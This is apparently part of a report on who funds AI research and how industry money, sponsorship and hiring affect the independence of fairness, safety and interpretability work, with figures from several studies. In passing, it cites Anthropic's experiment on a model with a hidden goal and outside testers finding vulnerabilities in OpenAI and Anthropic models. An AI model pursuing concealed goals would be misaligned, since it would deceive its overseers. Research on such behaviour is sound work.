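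A lot of good research needs little compute, though. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had gender and racial biases. They needed a well-chosen set of photographs and permission to use the products. Fairness researchers more often lack data than compute, because the company or its customer holds the data about the people a system affects. The argument that research needs a lot of compute is much stronger for interpretability, because some behaviour appears only in very large models.

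OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan suggests that companies can be unreliable funders of long projects. But the National Science Foundation, which owns no shares in AI companies, also cancelled grants midway. An institution can be independent of AI developers without being stable, or the reverse.

### Who takes company money

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied how many academics have financial ties to large technology companies. They searched the public CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 companies at any point in their careers. They counted professors with at least one paper on ethics or fairness since 2015 as working on AI ethics.

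Many CVs didn't contain enough information. The last column below shows the lowest and highest possible shares, depending on whether none or all of the unknown cases had received company money.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
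| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The 58% share for AI ethics professors, often cited as evidence that companies have bought influence over their critics, is the same as the share for AI professors in general. The table therefore suggests that ethics researchers are no more independent than their colleagues, but not that companies single them out. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student fellowships, 32 of the 33 ethics professors for whom they had enough information had some tie to companies. They looked at only four elite universities, which probably attract more company money than most.

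Newer data give a much lower figure for papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public or non-profit funders supported 51% of papers, about five times as many as companies did.

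The two results are compatible. A professor who won one Google award in 2012 and has since published 100 papers on public grants counts as funded in the first study but hardly affects the result of the second. The second also misses most of the research companies pay for, since their own employees have no grant to acknowledge. Counting authors' employers gives higher numbers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found at least one company author on about 28% of natural language processing papers.

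Industry ties may be closest among the most prominent researchers. In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 14% of authors in leading journals had ties to Meta, and that authors with six or more papers in those journals almost always had some industry tie. Companies may seek out successful researchers, or company data and money may help researchers succeed. Either way, a government looking for a well-known expert without such ties would have few to choose from.

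### Does the money change the results?

These counts don't show that company money changes researchers' conclusions. The best evidence that it can do so is from medicine. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews of clinical trials which found that company-sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor's product. This could happen even when the trials were rigorous, because the bias came partly from which results the companies published and how they interpreted them. Checking each paper's methods would not have revealed it.

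Tobacco companies influenced science mainly by choosing which topics to fund. From 1954 they jointly funded a research council with distinguished scientific advisers. By 1986 it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Much of the research was good, but it was about subjects other than the dangers of smoking. The public learned the motive only when lawsuits forced the companies to release documents.

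Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that AI companies have the same intention. They argue that applicants will shape their proposals to suit a funder even if it never asks them to. They also cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. The documents are direct evidence about employees, but much weaker evidence about professors with a grant.

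A proper test would compare company-funded and independent studies of the same AI systems, as medical researchers have done for drugs. No such comparison seems to exist for AI. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect some bias in studies of the funder's own product, and less in studies of, say, the mathematics of neural networks.

### The fairness conference

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is the main meeting for fairness research. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) published its 2022 accounts in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, at the organisers' request. Companies gave $260,000 of the $365,000 in sponsorship (71%). The conference cost $786,500, so companies paid for about a third of it. Registration fees brought in $187,000 and would have had to more than double to replace the company money.

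A single donor could replace the company money at the field's main conference for $260,000 a year, a tiny sum beside the hundreds of millions that foundations give to AI safety each year. Barocas and Hildebrandt doubt that foundation money would be better. Foundations often owe their wealth to the same industry and invest in it, and a conference that sought their grants might compete with civil rights groups that can't turn to companies. Barocas and Hildebrandt see sponsorship as a kind of tax on the firms that contribute most to the problems under discussion.

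FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* limits what a sponsor can buy. A company that gives $75,000 gets its logo on display, up to eight free places and a list of attendees who agree to share their details, but no say over papers or speakers. The steering committee can also refuse a sponsor. For 2022 it rejected Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google.

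Companies have more influence through people than through sponsorship. Microsoft gave FAccT $5,000 in 2022, the least of any sponsor, but listed 17 accepted papers, a keynote speaker and nine members of the steering committee among its contributions (Microsoft, 2022). One of the nine was Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the review. According to the review, 18 of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference.

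Young and colleagues describe a much more direct conflict of interest. Pymetrics sold software that scored job applicants, and in 2021 FAccT accepted an audit of it. Pymetrics had funded the university team and set the scope of the audit, and four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit tested the software against a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. The software passed, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited".

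The team disclosed all this in the published paper, and the result may well be correct. But Young and colleagues doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. The case also shows why researchers accept such terms. Pymetrics let the team see its source code, which an outsider with an independent grant could not have demanded.

Some people in the field share these worries. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers, and found that concern about industry's role was a major theme. One respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Only 60 of the 918 people invited replied, so the survey can't establish how common that view is. Respondents also recommended working more closely with practitioners, many of whom work for companies.

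### Experts who join the companies

Companies can also hire the people who might otherwise study them from outside. Celia Ford lists several cases from 2026 in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left university jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin went to Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

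Some of them had worked on how society should direct AI research. At Stanford, Jones built the model of how much to spend on reducing extinction risk. Kasirzadeh had served on FAccT's steering committee and co-wrote the study of how to bring AI ethics and AI safety together. Their future work may be just as good, but readers will now have to consider who employs them.

Pay is an obvious reason to move. Median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. To match this for 100 such researchers, an independent institute would need roughly $16 million to $25 million a year on top of their university salaries. That is more than the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing centre, and machine-learning researchers cost far more than economists.

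Matching salaries might not be enough, because access may be the stronger attraction. Ball argues that decisions made inside companies, out of public view, will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. Someone who agrees has a good reason to take a job at one of these companies, even at a professor's salary.

Ford compares the problem to officials who regulate an industry and later work for it. A professor who hopes for a job at a developer may soften their criticism of it years before applying. But Ford also cautions against exaggerating the loss, because universities have bad incentives of their own and people at the leading AI companies have so far been surprisingly free to criticise their employers.

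Researchers also leave companies for independent institutes. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 after leaving Google, which she says pushed her out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. Such people know how developers work and can use that knowledge at an independent institute. Without such institutes, a researcher who falls out with her employer may have to choose between joining a rival company and leaving the field.

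### Four kinds of institution

No existing kind of institution does well on all three of the things the argument asks for.

| Institution | Security of budget | Access to models | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Good for tenured professors, poor for compute and junior staff | Mostly public or open models | Depends on its share of company money |
| Non-profit | Poor if it has only a few donors | Mostly public models, others by agreement | Good if neither it nor its donors profit from developers |
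| Government institute | Depends on politics | Often includes unreleased models | Good, but politicians can interfere |
| Joint industry body or insurer | Good if the law requires companies to pay | Potentially the best | Poor, unless undetected risks cost it money |

A university can protect a professor's job, but the professor's research may still depend on company money. The Vector Institute in Toronto, which works closely with universities, gets most of its money from governments and about a third from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla think it is unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing that third has no effect on what the institute does in public. Imperial Tobacco once withdrew its support for a law conference at the University of Toronto after students there helped bring charges against a shop for selling tobacco to a minor.

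Non-profits such as DAIR can choose topics that no company would pay for. DAIR's early funding came from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, so its budget depends on their priorities. Some charitable funders also have a financial interest in the results. For example, a finding that hurt OpenAI would reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, which makes the foundation a poor choice to fund an audit of OpenAI.

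Government institutes have the best access of any outsiders, since developers let them test some models before release. Developers mostly grant that access voluntarily, and a government that wants its own AI industry to win may not welcome bad news about it. In June 2026, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which shows that government funding doesn't guarantee that findings will be published.

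Research bodies that an industry funds jointly have a worse record, and the tobacco council is the obvious example. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 with non-profit members, has a much better purpose. But the human rights group Access Now left because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed how the companies behaved.

The insurer that Trout proposes would also belong to the industry, but its incentives would differ. Tobacco companies gained from doubt about the harm their products did, whereas an insurer that pays for accidents loses money if it overlooks a danger. It could refuse to cover a developer that didn't let it inspect models or follow safety rules, which would give it more leverage to get access than any university has. Insurers in other industries have paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation.

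Insurers have also failed at this. Some charged too little in order to win customers, and others helped clients avoid liability by hiding information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout's insurer would cover only catastrophes, so it would have little reason to fund fairness research. It might also prefer to share its findings with members rather than the public.

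A compulsory levy could combine company money with outside control. Barocas and Hildebrandt say that, ideally, governments would tax the industry and let independent, democratically governed bodies distribute the money. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $33 million a year, more than three times CAISI's budget, if revenue continued at its rate from the first half of 2026. The cost to the company would be small, and it couldn't withdraw the money after an unfavorable result. But the levy would require a law, which a later government could repeal.

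### What insiders and outsiders have achieved

Many people who work on safety inside AI companies would reply that they can do more good there. They can study a model while it is still in training, run experiments no university could afford, and change the product themselves. An outsider who publishes an excellent paper about a flaw still depends on someone else to fix it.

Insiders have real achievements. Few outsiders could have run Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment on a model of that size, and OpenAI can monitor internal activity that outsiders normally can't see. Twitter's ethics team persuaded the company to drop its photo-cropping program, though users had publicly complained about it before the team tested it. But access doesn't guarantee influence. According to employees, Microsoft's ethics team warned about Bing Image Creator but didn't sway the company.

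Outsiders have done well where they could test a finished product or obtain data about its effects. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, the companies they had tested released more accurate face-recognition systems. Those companies had more photographs and engineers than the two researchers, and could have run the same test earlier. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health algorithm because they had patients' records. Without those records, even a very rich institute would probably have missed it.

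The most useful evidence is that Britain's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in OpenAI and Anthropic models that the companies' own staff had already examined. The companies had strong commercial reasons to find the flaws first, so outside testing can add something even where insiders have better access and more compute. The institute also had direct contact with people who could fix the flaws, which most outside critics lack.

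Collaboration between academia and industry often produces influential research. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) cites earlier work, mostly from other fields, in which joint publications had more impact than others. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a study in which academics with industry funding published more and said they could pursue more novel topics. Companies presumably choose partners who are already productive, so the funding may not be what made them productive. Impact is also weak evidence that researchers were free to publish unfavorable findings.

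The reply is therefore a good reason to keep funding teams inside companies, but not to fund only those teams. It is most convincing for interpretability research that needs the internals of the largest models. Outsiders can contribute a lot to robustness research if developers give them access. The case for independent funding is strongest for fairness research, where a modest grant can pay for a valuable audit and the company that sells the system has the least reason to commission one.

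Even then, auditors need access to companies' systems, and researchers often get it by signing non-disclosure agreements that can stop them from reporting what they find. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would make companies open their systems to academics with no ties to them. Such a law might cost the government very little. Without one, a developer can refuse access to any institute whose last report it disliked, however well funded the institute is.
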